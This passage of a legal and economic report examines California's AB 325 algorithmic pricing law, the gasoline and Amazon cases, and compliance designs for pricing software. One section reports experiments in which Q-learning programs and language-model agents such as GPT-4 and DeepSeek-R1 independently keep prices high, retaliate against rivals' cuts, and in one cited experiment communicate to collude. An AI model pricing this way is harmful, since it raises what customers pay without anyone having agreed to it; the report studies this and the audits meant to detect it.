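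Economides therefore argues that AB 325 did not change the law on price fixing. He quotes statements to that effect by the Attorney General and by the bill's supporters, the latter from an Assembly analysis. He also quotes a sentence that he attributes to the bill's drafters: "This subdivision does not constitute a change in, but is declaratory of, existing law."

That sentence is not in the enacted section 16729, and Economides does not say which version of the bill it came from. The defendants can argue that the legislature considered a declaration that would have helped the drivers and decided against it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators might have removed the sentence for other reasons. Other parts of the bill, such as the ban on coercion, did change the law, and legislators might also have thought the sentence unnecessary once clause (a) was limited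 to agreements "in violation of this chapter".

The missing sentence probably matters less than it seems to. If clause (a) prohibits only agreements that the Cartwright Act already prohibited, the drivers can use the older provisions for purchases made before 2026. The complaint does cite section 16720, the Act's long-standing definition of an illegal trust, alongside section 16729(a). If clause (a) prohibits something new, the drivers would need it to apply to the earlier years, and the presumption would be against them.

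The drivers therefore have an incentive to read clause (a) narrowly for purchases before 2026 and broadly for later ones, but they cannot consistently do both. A broad reading that applied only from January 2026 would also be worth much less, because under the assumptions above, about $39 million of the $277 million overcharge falls between that date and the filing of the suit.

### What regulators have done

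California created the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight in 2023 as an independent watchdog within the California Energy Commission. The division can investigate companies and refer possible violations for prosecution. In a November 2025 letter addressed to "gasoline market colleagues," it quoted AB 325's two prohibitions, most of the definition of a common pricing algorithm and the pleading rule. It did not accuse anyone in the letter or explain how it would interpret the law.

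The letter could still matter in a later case, because wilfulness affects civil penalties under SB 763 and a company that received the letter would find it hard to claim it had not heard of AB 325.

In spring 2026, as the war with Iran pushed up fuel costs, the watchdog contacted retailers whose prices seemed higher than their costs justified, then subpoenaed some that did not cooperate. Its director, Tai Milder, told legislators in May that the stations charging unusually high prices all belonged to major brands, and that some had cut their prices by 50 cents a gallon or more after a call from his staff. Transport Topics' *California Fuel Watchdog Subpoenas Gas Stations Over Prices*, which reported his remarks, does not mention pricing software.

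A price cut of 50 cents suggests that these stations had been charging far more than they needed to, but it is not evidence of collusion. The watchdog was looking for stations with unusually high prices, and stations that coordinated successfully would tend to have similar prices.

The watchdog's first big case came on 1 December 2026, when the state sued Pilot Travel Centers and Tartan Oil, subsidiaries of Berkshire Hathaway. The Governor of California's *California sues Berkshire Hathaway subsidiaries, alleging widespread gas price manipulation* (2026) credits the watchdog with spotting the alleged scheme. Pilot denies the allegations, as Reyes-Velarde (2026) reports in *Gas market manipulation cost Californians millions, state lawsuit alleges*. The suit concerns the gasoline market in 2023, well before AB 325. The watchdog's list of its enforcement work up to the day of the suit mentions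 AB 325 only once, in the entry for the November letter.

According to Economides, Canadian authorities opened an inquiry into Kalibrate's fuel pricing in 2024. In an affidavit supporting a subpoena, a senior investigator wrote that the Commissioner had "reason to believe" that Kalibrate collects sensitive price, cost and output data from petrol stations and produces pricing guidance for them, and that this probably reduces competition.

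The affidavit describes this as a suspicion that justified asking for evidence, although Economides writes that the investigator "found" it. The passages he quotes also leave open the main factual question in the Californian case. Kalibrate could collect private data from every station but use each station's data only to advise that station, which is how it has described its software.

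## Amazon and the ban on coercion

The gasoline drivers sued under clause (a), so they have to prove an illegal agreement. Under clause (b), they would instead have to prove that someone coerced a station into adopting the software's prices. Morgan Lewis considers clause (b), unlike clause (a), a significant change to California law. The legislature did not define "coerces".

California's suit against Amazon is a useful test of the clause, even though it dates from 2022 and so relies on older law. The Attorney General accuses Amazon of punishing sellers whose products cost less on other websites.

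### What coercion means in California

The main precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Kolling v. Dow Jones & Co* (1982), about the price of the Wall Street Journal. Walter Kolling bought newspapers from the publisher, Dow Jones, and resold them around San Francisco. Dow Jones suggested a price and did not want its distributors to charge more. When one did, a company representative warned him to cut his prices, and he reluctantly complied. Dow Jones gave notice of termination to a distributor in Sacramento after an internal memo recommended not mentioning prices to him. Kolling lost his distributorship too. A jury awarded a total of about $165,000 to Kolling and the man who had tried to buy his business, and the appeals court upheld the award.

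Dow Jones argued that it could not conspire with itself. The court agreed, but held that a supplier forms an illegal combination with its distributors if it coerces them into restraints to which they "involuntarily adhere". (The California Senate Judiciary Committee misquoted this as "voluntarily" in its analysis of AB 325, which reverses the meaning.)

Under *Kolling*, a supplier may suggest prices, try to persuade distributors to charge them, and announce that it will not sell to anyone who refuses, but it may not take "affirmative action" to make unwilling distributors comply. The court saw Dow Jones' suggestions as disguised threats because the distributorships were valuable and the company could cancel them without giving a reason.

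Dow Jones was keeping prices down, which benefited its readers, but this was no defense because the distributors had still lost the freedom to set their own prices. Clause (b) does not mention high prices either, so a vendor that forced a landlord to cut its rents might also violate it. *Kolling* is weaker authority on this point than it was in 1982, because it relied on a federal decision against maximum resale prices that the US Supreme Court overruled in 1997.

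California judges can also use a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3408. Vertical Restraints* (2023). It defines coercion as conduct that interferes with a reseller's freedom to sell according to its own judgment. Jurors may consider whether the defendant punished or threatened the reseller for ignoring suggestions, made an important benefit depend on following them, or required approval to depart from them. They may also compare the two sides' bargaining power.

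Under the instruction, a threat to stop doing business can be coercion, but a company's independent decision to stop is not. A vendor can probably announce that it serves only landlords who charge its recommended rents, and drop Landlord A when A doesn't, without breaking the law under *Kolling*. If the vendor instead phones A and offers to restore the service once A's rent is back at $2,200, that looks much more like coercion.

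It is unclear whether clause (b) keeps this exception. *Kolling* allowed a supplier to refuse to deal because a company acting alone has not formed a combination, and clause (b) does not require a combination. A vendor would answer that legislators chose a word whose established meaning excludes a simple refusal to deal. This argument seems slightly better, since the jury instruction makes the exception part of the definition of coercion.

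The Senate committee described coercion more broadly, as imposing negative consequences. Its examples were charging a financial penalty, withholding a financial benefit, hiding or demoting a person's listings, and changing the algorithm to work against that person. The committee was commenting on the June 2025 draft, but the final text kept the word "coerces".

### The objection that coercion is not an antitrust concept

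*Kolling* and the 2003 jury instruction show that AB 325's opponents were wrong to say coercion is not an antitrust concept. But the older law used coercion differently, as a way to prove a combination, and the plaintiff still had to show that the combination illegally restrained trade.

In *Kolling*, the court treated price fixing as illegal per se but applied the rule of reason to limits on distributors' territories. Clause (b) doesn't make that distinction. A vendor that coerced a landlord into leaving flats empty could violate it even if a court would have found the restraint reasonable under the older law.

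The older cases also concern suppliers and the businesses that resell their goods. A rent software company doesn't supply the flats, so it might have argued that those cases did not apply to it, but clause (b) removes that argument.

The opponents had a better point when they said they knew of no developer that had coerced a customer, since the sponsors' example of coercion was a wholesaler pressuring a retailer.

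### Where persuasion ends

Software companies have many ways to encourage customers to accept recommendations. The table applies the jury instruction and the Senate committee's examples to some of them, assuming that the customer could otherwise set its own price.

| Practice | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|
| The recommended price is the default | Probably not, if changing it is easy |
| Auto-accept is on when the customer first uses the software | Probably not, if the customer knows and can switch it off |
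| An adviser phones to argue for the recommendation | No, unless the adviser threatens something |
| The vendor's adviser must approve any other price | Quite possibly, because needing approval is one of the jury instruction's factors |
| Customers who accept most recommendations get a discount | It depends on the size of the discount and whether the customer could go elsewhere |
| The vendor cuts off other software the customer needs | Probably, if the vendor does it to change the customer's price |

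RealPage allegedly sent disputes over rents to the property manager's boss, which came close to requiring approval. But the boss worked for the landlord, so the landlord still decided.

Discounts are the hardest case, because withholding a financial benefit is one of the committee's examples. In the earlier two-landlord example, once both charge $2,200, each can gain $2,000 a month by undercutting the other. A discount of $2,100 a month for accepting every recommendation would more than offset that gain. The discount comes to $21 a flat each month, so it is possible only if the software is expensive.

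Even then, A might accept the discount willingly, but under *Kolling*, coercion requires that a distributor comply against its will. Tenants would probably do better under clause (a), arguing that the vendor had contracted to pay competing landlords to keep their rents high.

### What Amazon allegedly did

According to the Attorney General, Amazon bars merchants from offering lower prices on other websites, sometimes including their own. Legal Reader, citing the Guardian, reports that the suit accuses Amazon of using automated tools to track prices on competing websites. If a product is cheaper elsewhere, Amazon may remove its "Buy Box" (the part of the page with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons), make the listing less prominent, or suspend the seller.

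PYMNTS's *California Claims Amazon Punishes Sellers for Lower Prices on Other Sites* describes some of the evidence. One seller testified that he lost the Buy Box because his product was one cent cheaper at Walmart. Another regained the Buy Box after he raised his price on Wayfair.

Suppose a seller wants to keep $26 from each lamp. If selling on Amazon costs $14 a lamp and selling on another site costs $8, the seller can charge $40 on Amazon and $34 on the other site. Once Amazon removes the buttons, the seller can cut its Amazon price to $34 and keep only $20 a lamp, or charge $40 everywhere. If most of its sales are on Amazon, it will probably charge $40 everywhere, and customers on the other site will pay $6 more.

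The state makes a separate accusation about vendors, the brands that sell goods to Amazon wholesale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Exposes Amazon Price Fixing Scheme* (2026) describes three ways in which Amazon allegedly used them to raise prices at competing shops:

- If Amazon and a rival kept matching each other's price cuts, one of them agreed through the vendor to raise its price or temporarily stop selling the product, and the other then raised its price too.
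- A rival ended a discount at Amazon's request, which the vendor passed on, and Amazon then matched the higher price.
- The vendor withdrew the product from a cheaper rival, and Amazon then raised its price.

Court documents unsealed in April 2026 accuse Amazon of coercing Levi Strauss and other well-known brands, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Alleged Price-Fixing Targets Walmart, Home Depot* (2026). But some of the vendors' emails sound more eager than frightened. One vendor, quoted in the California Attorney General's *Naming Names* (2026), promised to help Amazon "hunt the disrupters in the market". This email is good evidence of cooperation, which helps the state prove an agreement, but it would be less useful for proving coercion. However, a vendor that depended on Amazon might have felt it had to sound enthusiastic.

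### Amazon's defence and the 2026 rulings

Amazon calls the claims "entirely false and misguided". It says it is consistently identified as America's lowest-priced online retailer and that the state wants it to feature higher prices. This is a reasonable defence of ceasing to promote a $40 lamp that costs $34 elsewhere, since a customer who buys it on Amazon gets a bad deal. The defence is less convincing if Amazon restores the buttons after the seller raises its price elsewhere, because the lamp still costs $40 on Amazon.

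In April 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court denied Amazon summary judgment on one of the company's own claims, which concerned the removal of the buttons. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026) describes this as a finding that Amazon cannot show that the practice is legal or good for competition. But a denial of summary judgment normally means only that a party has not won without a trial, so Amazon can probably still try to prove both points.

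The state was less successful with its request for a preliminary injunction against the alleged price fixing through vendors. *Judge likely to deny California’s bid to stop Amazon’s alleged price fixing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman was sceptical at a hearing on 27 August because the state had relied on evidence from 2023. He then refused the injunction and criticised the state for a "last-minute request" about conduct it had not shown to be continuing, according to Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*.

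That decision was about whether the state needed protection before trial, and it did not clear Amazon of price fixing. Schulman also rejected Amazon's argument that the complaint did not allow the state to seek the injunction. According to the Expert Institute, he pointed out that the complaint already described Amazon's agreements with wholesale suppliers as restraints of trade.

Two days before the hearing, MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026) reported that Amazon had asked for summary judgment on claims about its policies for third-party sellers. Amazon argued that Walmart, Target and Costco set their own prices, so nobody can blame Amazon's policies for what those shops charge. It also said that the state had added the price-fixing claims too late.

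The trial is set for 19 January 2027 but will probably start later. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that a California judge has called a January start unrealistic.

### Whether clause (b) would cover the same conduct

AB 325 would not normally apply to events in 2023. But suppose Amazon removed the buttons from a seller's product today because its software had found a lower price at Walmart:

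| Requirement | Alleged fact | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A methodology that uses competitor data | The software checks prices on rival websites | Yes |
| Influence on a price | Sellers change prices to keep or regain the buttons | Yes |
| Use by two or more persons | Amazon uses the software to police sellers | Probably not |
| Coercion | A seller loses the buttons, and many sellers depend on Amazon | Probably |
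| A recommended price | Amazon objects to a lower price elsewhere | Unclear |
| The same or similar products | The same product is on both websites | Yes |

The state would have the most trouble showing that Amazon's software is "used by two or more persons". Thousands of sellers may be subject to the software, but that does not make them its users. If Amazon also gave sellers a tool that used the same method to suggest prices, the sellers would be using that method too, and the state would have a much stronger case.

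The state would also need to identify a recommended price. A seller can satisfy Amazon by charging less on Amazon or more at Walmart, so Amazon controls the difference between the two prices without necessarily recommending either. If Amazon told the seller which price would bring the buttons back, a court could more easily call that a recommendation.

Coercion would be easier to prove. Removing the buttons resembles the Senate committee's example of hiding someone's listings. One seller also told the state, "We have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it." Amazon could reply that it is only deciding what to promote in its own shop, much as a supplier may decide which customers to serve. That argument is weaker if Amazon uses the buttons to bargain over prices on other websites.

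Clause (b) fits the alleged scheme with vendors even less well. Amazon's requests may have come from employees rather than an algorithm, and a brand such as Levi Strauss does not set Walmart's retail prices. A brand does control whether Walmart can stock its jeans, and "commercial term" includes availability, but the state would have to show that a common pricing algorithm had recommended withdrawing the jeans.

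### A franchisor that requires one pricing tool

A petrol brand that requires its franchised stations to use one pricing tool would be at greater risk under clause (b). If the stations are separate businesses, at least two persons use the tool, and it probably uses nearby rivals' prices. The remaining issue is whether the brand coerces the stations to charge the recommended prices.

Requiring a station to install the tool is not enough to violate the ban, because the owner may still be free to ignore the tool's recommended prices. So even if some brands control which software their franchisees use, as the gasoline drivers allege, that would not prove a violation by itself. Requiring owners to get the brand's approval for every price that differs from the recommended one would be much riskier for the brand.

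A financial penalty would be riskier still, and even a small one could deter price cuts. In the earlier example of a town with ten stations, three charged 6 cents more, and any of them could gain $37 a day by going back to the old price. A charge of $40 a day for rejecting the recommended price would outweigh that gain.

If the franchise contract required the recommended price, a plaintiff might not need clause (b). In *Mailand v. Burckle* (1978), the California Supreme Court considered a contract that let others set a station's gasoline price in return for a guaranteed 7% profit. UpCounsel's *California Antitrust Law* summarises the rule from that case as barring a seller from setting a buyer's resale price by contract or coercion, even if the price is reasonable. A brand that supplies its stations' fuel could violate that rule. It could also violate clause (a) if it fixed the price with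 a common pricing algorithm. A brand that owns its stations could not violate clause (b) by setting their prices, unless a court treated its subsidiaries as separate persons.

### What the COMPETE Act adds

The Cartwright Act had no equivalent of section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation by a single firm, so California had to accuse Amazon of making illegal agreements. The COMPETE Act (AB 1776) adds such a prohibition from January 2027. It also covers monopsony, a buyer's power to keep down what it pays.

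| | Clause (b) | COMPETE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithm | Required | Not required |
| Market power | Not mentioned | Must be "substantial", which the Act does not define |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors and anyone injured | The Attorney General and district attorneys |
| Exemptions | End consumers | Some small businesses, and market power lawfully gained through better products or services |

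The COMPETE Act looks like a better fit than clause (b) for Amazon's removal of the buttons, because the state would not have to show that anyone else used the software. Morrison Foerster explains that prosecutors must first show an anticompetitive purpose or immediate effect, such as higher prices on other websites. Amazon could then argue that it was protecting customers from bad deals. The state would have to prove that Amazon could have protected them in a less restrictive way, perhaps by leaving the buttons in place and telling customers about the lower price.

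The Act is not retroactive, so the state cannot apply it to Amazon's conduct in 2023. After the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, legislators weakened it by removing private parties' right to sue and its limits on how far California courts could rely on federal decisions. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that some of the bill's biggest supporters considered it a hollow victory.

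The American Economic Liberties Project was one of AB 325's sponsors. Its *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* warns that the Attorney General appears unable to bring single-firm claims on behalf of the state's residents, though he can for other Cartwright Act violations. A late amendment also removed single-firm claims from the Unfair Competition Law, one of the two statutes behind the Amazon suit. A shopper or seller harmed by a dominant company's pricing software may therefore still have to rely on the Cartwright Act's older provisions or clause (b).

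## Separate AI pricing agents that reach high prices on their own

In the cases so far, one company's software or website connects the sellers. Suppose instead that Landlords A and B each write their own pricing program, share no data and never talk, yet both programs settle on $2,200, the rent a cartel would charge. Economists have produced this kind of result in simulated markets, first with simple learning programs and more recently with language models.

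### What two simple programs learned

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known early experiment. Two sellers offered similar products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

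Each seller used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of scores, with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 scores. After each round the program updates one score. With the settings the economists studied most closely, the formula was:

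New score = 85% of the old score + 15% of (this round's profit + 95% of the best score in the next row)

Because the formula includes the next row, a price cut that earns a lot today can get a low score if the rival usually responds by cutting its own price. The programs first chose prices at random, then gradually switched to those with the best scores. They had no information about demand, could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

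The economists measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the monopoly level. With these settings, the two programs' profits averaged 85%. Profits reached 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High profits alone do not show that the programs were coordinating, since each might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To test for coordination, Calvano and his co-authors forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the programs had no memory or gave no weight to future profits, so that retaliation could not deter them, profits stayed close to the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated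 Price Competition* (2024) also warns against treating every high algorithmic price as collusion.

This is good evidence that the programs had learned to retaliate, much as Landlord B might respond to A's rent cut by returning its own rent to $2,000. But they learned slowly. With settings in the middle of the range tested, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. A seller that changed its price every hour would need 97 years to complete that many rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier.

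### Language models that start with high prices

Language models have already learned from huge amounts of text, so a seller can use one without this training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in almost the same simulated market. In each round, each agent received its costs, its sales and profits, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and notes it had written earlier. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told it to avoid price wars, and nobody told it that its competitor was also a program.

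The economists compared two sets of instructions. One told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Across 300 rounds, both led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought total profits close to the monopoly level, while the second produced an average price of 1.69. The economists also told agents with the second set of instructions to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This should have made undercutting more attractive, but the average price hardly changed.

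Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the economists returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 0.04 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore seem to influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

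In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79. Average profits were 27.19, compared with 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. That is about 43% on Calvano's scale, half of what the Q-learning programs achieved, but GPT-5.2 took 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

### What makes the high prices disappear

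These agents had identical instructions and only one competitor each, but real sellers differ much more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" agents short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
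|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

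If these results carried over to real markets, coordinated high prices would be a greater risk in a town with two or three petrol stations than in a city with dozens of landlords. However, differences between sellers can also make coordination easier. In the test with two model sizes, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. The study first paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairs had reached competitive prices. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round. They moved to competitive prices when they saw only summaries of their own results and chose a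 range of prices for the next 25 rounds.

In further tests, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change. The size of these effects is uncertain because each test had only five runs and the results varied widely.

The same experiments suggest why a seller might buy such an agent even if no competitor had one. The second type earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profits against four of the conventional programs, mostly by undercutting them. The first type could also raise prices when its competitor wasn't a language model. In one run, the competitor followed a simple rule, raising its price after a sale and lowering it after a round without one. The agent matched each increase, and by round 21 both sellers were charging the highest price allowed.

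### How much the experiments show about real markets

Critics have good reasons to doubt the Q-learning results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices. It also cites research in which collusion disappeared with enough random experimentation, and other work in which it broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a market.

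The long training period is now a weaker objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs. Language models start without any such training. The objection that the results are fragile still applies. The table above suggests that coordination between language models is fragile too, although it persists despite some differences between sellers.

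Better software might even make coordination harder. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes theoretical models in which accurate forecasts encourage firms to cheat on a cartel. If a hotel's program predicts a very busy weekend, undercutting the other hotels that weekend becomes more profitable.

These experiments all used simulated markets. Each seller offered one product, high prices did not attract new competitors, and no manager overruled the software. Companies including Delta and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider this too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The closest field evidence is the study of German petrol stations, but the researchers could not tell which software each station used. The experiments show that separate agents can keep prices high and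 suggest when this is likely, but they do not show how often it happens in real markets or how much more customers pay.

### Why AB 325 does not cover separate programs

If A and B each wrote their own program, neither program is "used by two or more persons", so neither is a common pricing algorithm, which clauses (a) and (b) both require. This is true even though both programs read the same advertised rents.

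The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited Calvano's experiment in its analysis of AB 325 and mentioned scholars' concern that algorithms could learn to collude. The legislature still limited the bill to shared algorithms.

The tenants could turn to the older parts of the Cartwright Act, but those require a combination. Their best argument would be that the programs retaliate against rent cuts, just as members of a cartel do. But the owners of Ohlhausen's desert petrol stations could legally retaliate against one another, as long as each decided alone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) states that high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful. It contrasts this with *Topkins*, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

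The agents' notes would not help much to prove an agreement either. A note to "avoid a price war" may look bad to a jury, but a manager working alone could lawfully write the same thing.

Messages between agents would be more useful to the tenants. Fish and her co-authors mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated with each other to collude. If A's agent proposed $2,200 by email and B's agent accepted, the tenants could point to an exchange of promises. A court would then have to decide whether the landlords were responsible for a deal that neither had asked for or knew about.

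### Two sellers who use the same language model

The case is harder if A and B use the same general language model, which they also use to write emails. Each gives the model nearby landlords' advertised rents and asks what to charge.

The tenants could argue that this is a common pricing algorithm. The definition covers "any methodology" and has no exception for general-purpose tools or public data. The same model turns rivals' rents into a recommendation for both landlords. RealPage's LRO would probably meet the definition, even though its users also entered rivals' rents themselves.

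Economic theory gives this argument some support. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers who rely on the same model, which may have a built-in tendency to recommend high prices. The more closely its answers follow that tendency, the more likely both sellers are to receive high recommendations. The paper calculates that below a certain level of consistency, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome, but above it the shared model can lead to collusion. Businesses usually want consistent answers, and that sensible preference could make collusion more likely.

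The landlords could reply that a language model becomes a pricing method only when someone tells it how to price. On this view, A's methodology is the model plus A's instructions, data and limits on rent changes, so it differs from B's. The experiments support this reply. Changing a few lines of instructions changed GPT-4's prices considerably, and the information an agent could see largely determined whether prices ended up high or competitive. If using the same software were enough to share an algorithm, two landlords who calculated rents with the same spreadsheet program would be sharing one too.

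The landlords have the better argument if each has written its own detailed instructions. Their argument is weaker if both paste in a list of rents and ask what to charge, because the model then supplies nearly the whole method. It is weakest if they use a ready-made pricing assistant whose instructions someone else wrote for all its users. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT has offered such assistants. An assistant of this kind would probably be a common pricing algorithm if it used competitors' prices.

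Even then, clause (a) would require an agreement that illegally restrains trade. Each landlord has a contract with an AI company, but a court that followed *Gibson* would probably treat it as an ordinary sales contract. The landlords' use of the same model also does not suggest that they agreed with each other. Landlord A would have a reason to pay for a general language model even if no other landlord had one, so sharing a model is weaker evidence of an agreement than sharing a subscription to rent software. Clause (b) would not help the tenants, because nobody forced either landlord to accept a recommendation.

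The result could change if a landlords' association sent its members instructions that discouraged undercutting and the members promised one another to use them. The members would then have agreed to use a shared method.

Sellers may also use these models in good faith. In 2024, Fish and her co-authors asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers and received the answer that it would not. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official whom they quote, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company does not make an agreement with a competitor merely by failing to understand its pricing software.

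### Proposals that do not depend on an agreement

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a federal bill in 2024 that would ban pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using nonpublic competitor data. According to the bill's summary, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), it would also give law enforcement an audit tool. The ban would not cover the agents in Fish's experiments, because the only competitor data they received was prices that any customer could see.

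An audit could be more useful. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical test that a regulator could run on the data a pricing algorithm collects, to check whether the algorithm plausibly behaves like a seller that is not colluding. The regulator would not need to find an agreement. But according to the paper, tests that look for retaliation can miss programs that keep prices high without it.

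An audit of a language model would need to cover its instructions as well as its code. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* uses a simulation with Google's Gemini to suggest that language itself may drive collusion. Bichler and colleagues add that an auditor who examined only the instructions and the model would miss how the seller had set up the agent, including whether it could see competitors' prices.

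Another approach is to change how the programs work. The paper on two-sided markets proposes subtracting a penalty from the rewards in the Q-learning formula to discourage high prices. The right penalty depends on the market, so a regulator would need to know a lot about each one. A language model that prices from written instructions has no such formula to adjust, but a regulator could limit the information it receives. Ohlhausen's objection that a judge cannot order a station owner to ignore the sign across the road is weaker here, because a programmer can easily keep a competitor's prices out of the software. Without those prices, however, the agent could not match a rival's discounts.

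Keppo and co-authors prefer to make coordination harder by encouraging sellers to use different algorithms and limiting the data they share. They also suggest that merger reviews consider whether a merger would give sellers the same pricing objectives. They cite research by others on online marketplaces that display cheaper sellers more prominently, which gives each seller a stronger reason to undercut the others. A marketplace could do this without knowing what software its sellers use, but it would not help with flats or petrol sold outside the marketplace.

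California considered a much simpler rule in SB 295. The bill would have covered A and B's separate programs if they used competitor data, without requiring proof of an agreement or a shared method. But it would also have banned a program that lowers a shop's prices whenever a competitor has a sale.

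## What the law means for software vendors and their customers

AB 325 as enacted does not stop a shop from using a program that matches its competitors' sale prices, unless the program is part of an illegal agreement or someone coerces a user into following its prices. The shop and its vendor still need a way to judge how close their arrangement comes to such an agreement or to coercion.

Most published advice comes from law firms that usually defend companies. They have reason to be cautious, since a client is more likely to complain about a tool that led to a lawsuit than about a legal tool it never bought. Some overstate the law. Troutman Pepper Locke, for example, warns of liability for tacit coordination even without an agreement among competitors. Without one, a plaintiff suing under clause (a) would need some other illegal agreement, such as a licence that itself restrains trade.

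### Six questions about a pricing tool

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does anyone else use the tool? | If not, it isn't a common pricing algorithm |
| Does it use competitor data? | If not, it isn't a common pricing algorithm |
| Whose data is it, and how old? | Rivals' current private data suggests that users agreed to exchange it |
| Who decides the final price? | Users who let the tool decide have given up more of their independence |
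| What do users know about one another? | A firm can hardly agree with rivals if it doesn't know that any of them use the tool |
| Does anyone penalise a user for declining? | A penalty may be coercion, which requires no agreement |

AB 325 sets no age at which competitor data becomes safe to use. Ryan, Loring and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*, describe three months as an emerging standard for training data, citing settlements with two landlords and RealPage's settlement with Nevada. But RealPage's federal judgment requires 12 months. The Nevada settlement is also more lenient about rent recommendations. According to RealPage, it may calculate rents in Nevada with other landlords' private data if the data is at least three months old, anonymous and combined from at least ten properties.

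If tenants sign one-year leases evenly through the year, about three quarters of the leases in force are more than three months old. A program limited to leases that old could still use the rents that most of a rival's tenants are paying today. The federal judgment prevents this by also excluding leases that are still in force, so it is a safer model for a vendor that wants one rule for the whole country.

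### Six designs compared

The risks below are for AB 325 only. They assume that nobody coerces a user and that there is no separate evidence of collusion, such as emails between rivals.

| Design | Common pricing algorithm? | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that one company writes and uses alone | No | Very low | There is no second user |
| A vendor's tool that uses only the client's own data | No, unless the vendor trained it on rivals' data | Low | The client learns nothing about its rivals |
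| The same tool with rivals' public prices added | Yes | Low to moderate | Users exchange nothing private |
| A tool that pools users' nonpublic data | Yes | High | Giving up private data makes most sense if rivals do the same |
| A pooled tool with auto-accept | Yes | Very high | Users also let the tool set their prices |
| A tool that sets pay | Yes, if employers share it and it uses competitors' pay data | Low to high | The risk depends mostly on the data |

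A program that looks like an in-house tool may have several users. If a management company writes its own program and uses it to set rents for ten separate owners, a court could decide that the owners are using it too. The risk is lower if the ten owners are subsidiaries of one parent. Crowell & Moring's *New California Algorithmic Pricing Law Could Have Far Reaching Effects* (2025) lists possible defences, including *Copperweld*, a US Supreme Court decision that a parent company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary.

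Using public prices brings a vendor's tool within the definition, but it is weak evidence of an agreement. Wentong Zheng, an antitrust scholar quoted by the University of Florida, says collusion is much harder to show when software relies only on public data. How the tool reacts to the data also matters. A careful shopkeeper would follow rivals' prices both up and down, as some tools do. If a tool followed them only up, its users would lose customers to any rival that cut its prices, so they would seem to be counting on their rivals not to cut them.

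Auto-accept is a problem mainly when the tool uses pooled data. Ryan and his co-authors advise companies to avoid automatic price changes, but a shop with 5,000 products can't review every price each night. If the tool uses only the shop's own costs and sales, automation adds almost no risk under AB 325. If the tool uses pooled data, automation weakens the defence that each user made its own decisions. Users could keep some of that defence by setting their own price limits and reviewing large changes themselves.

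### Tools that set pay

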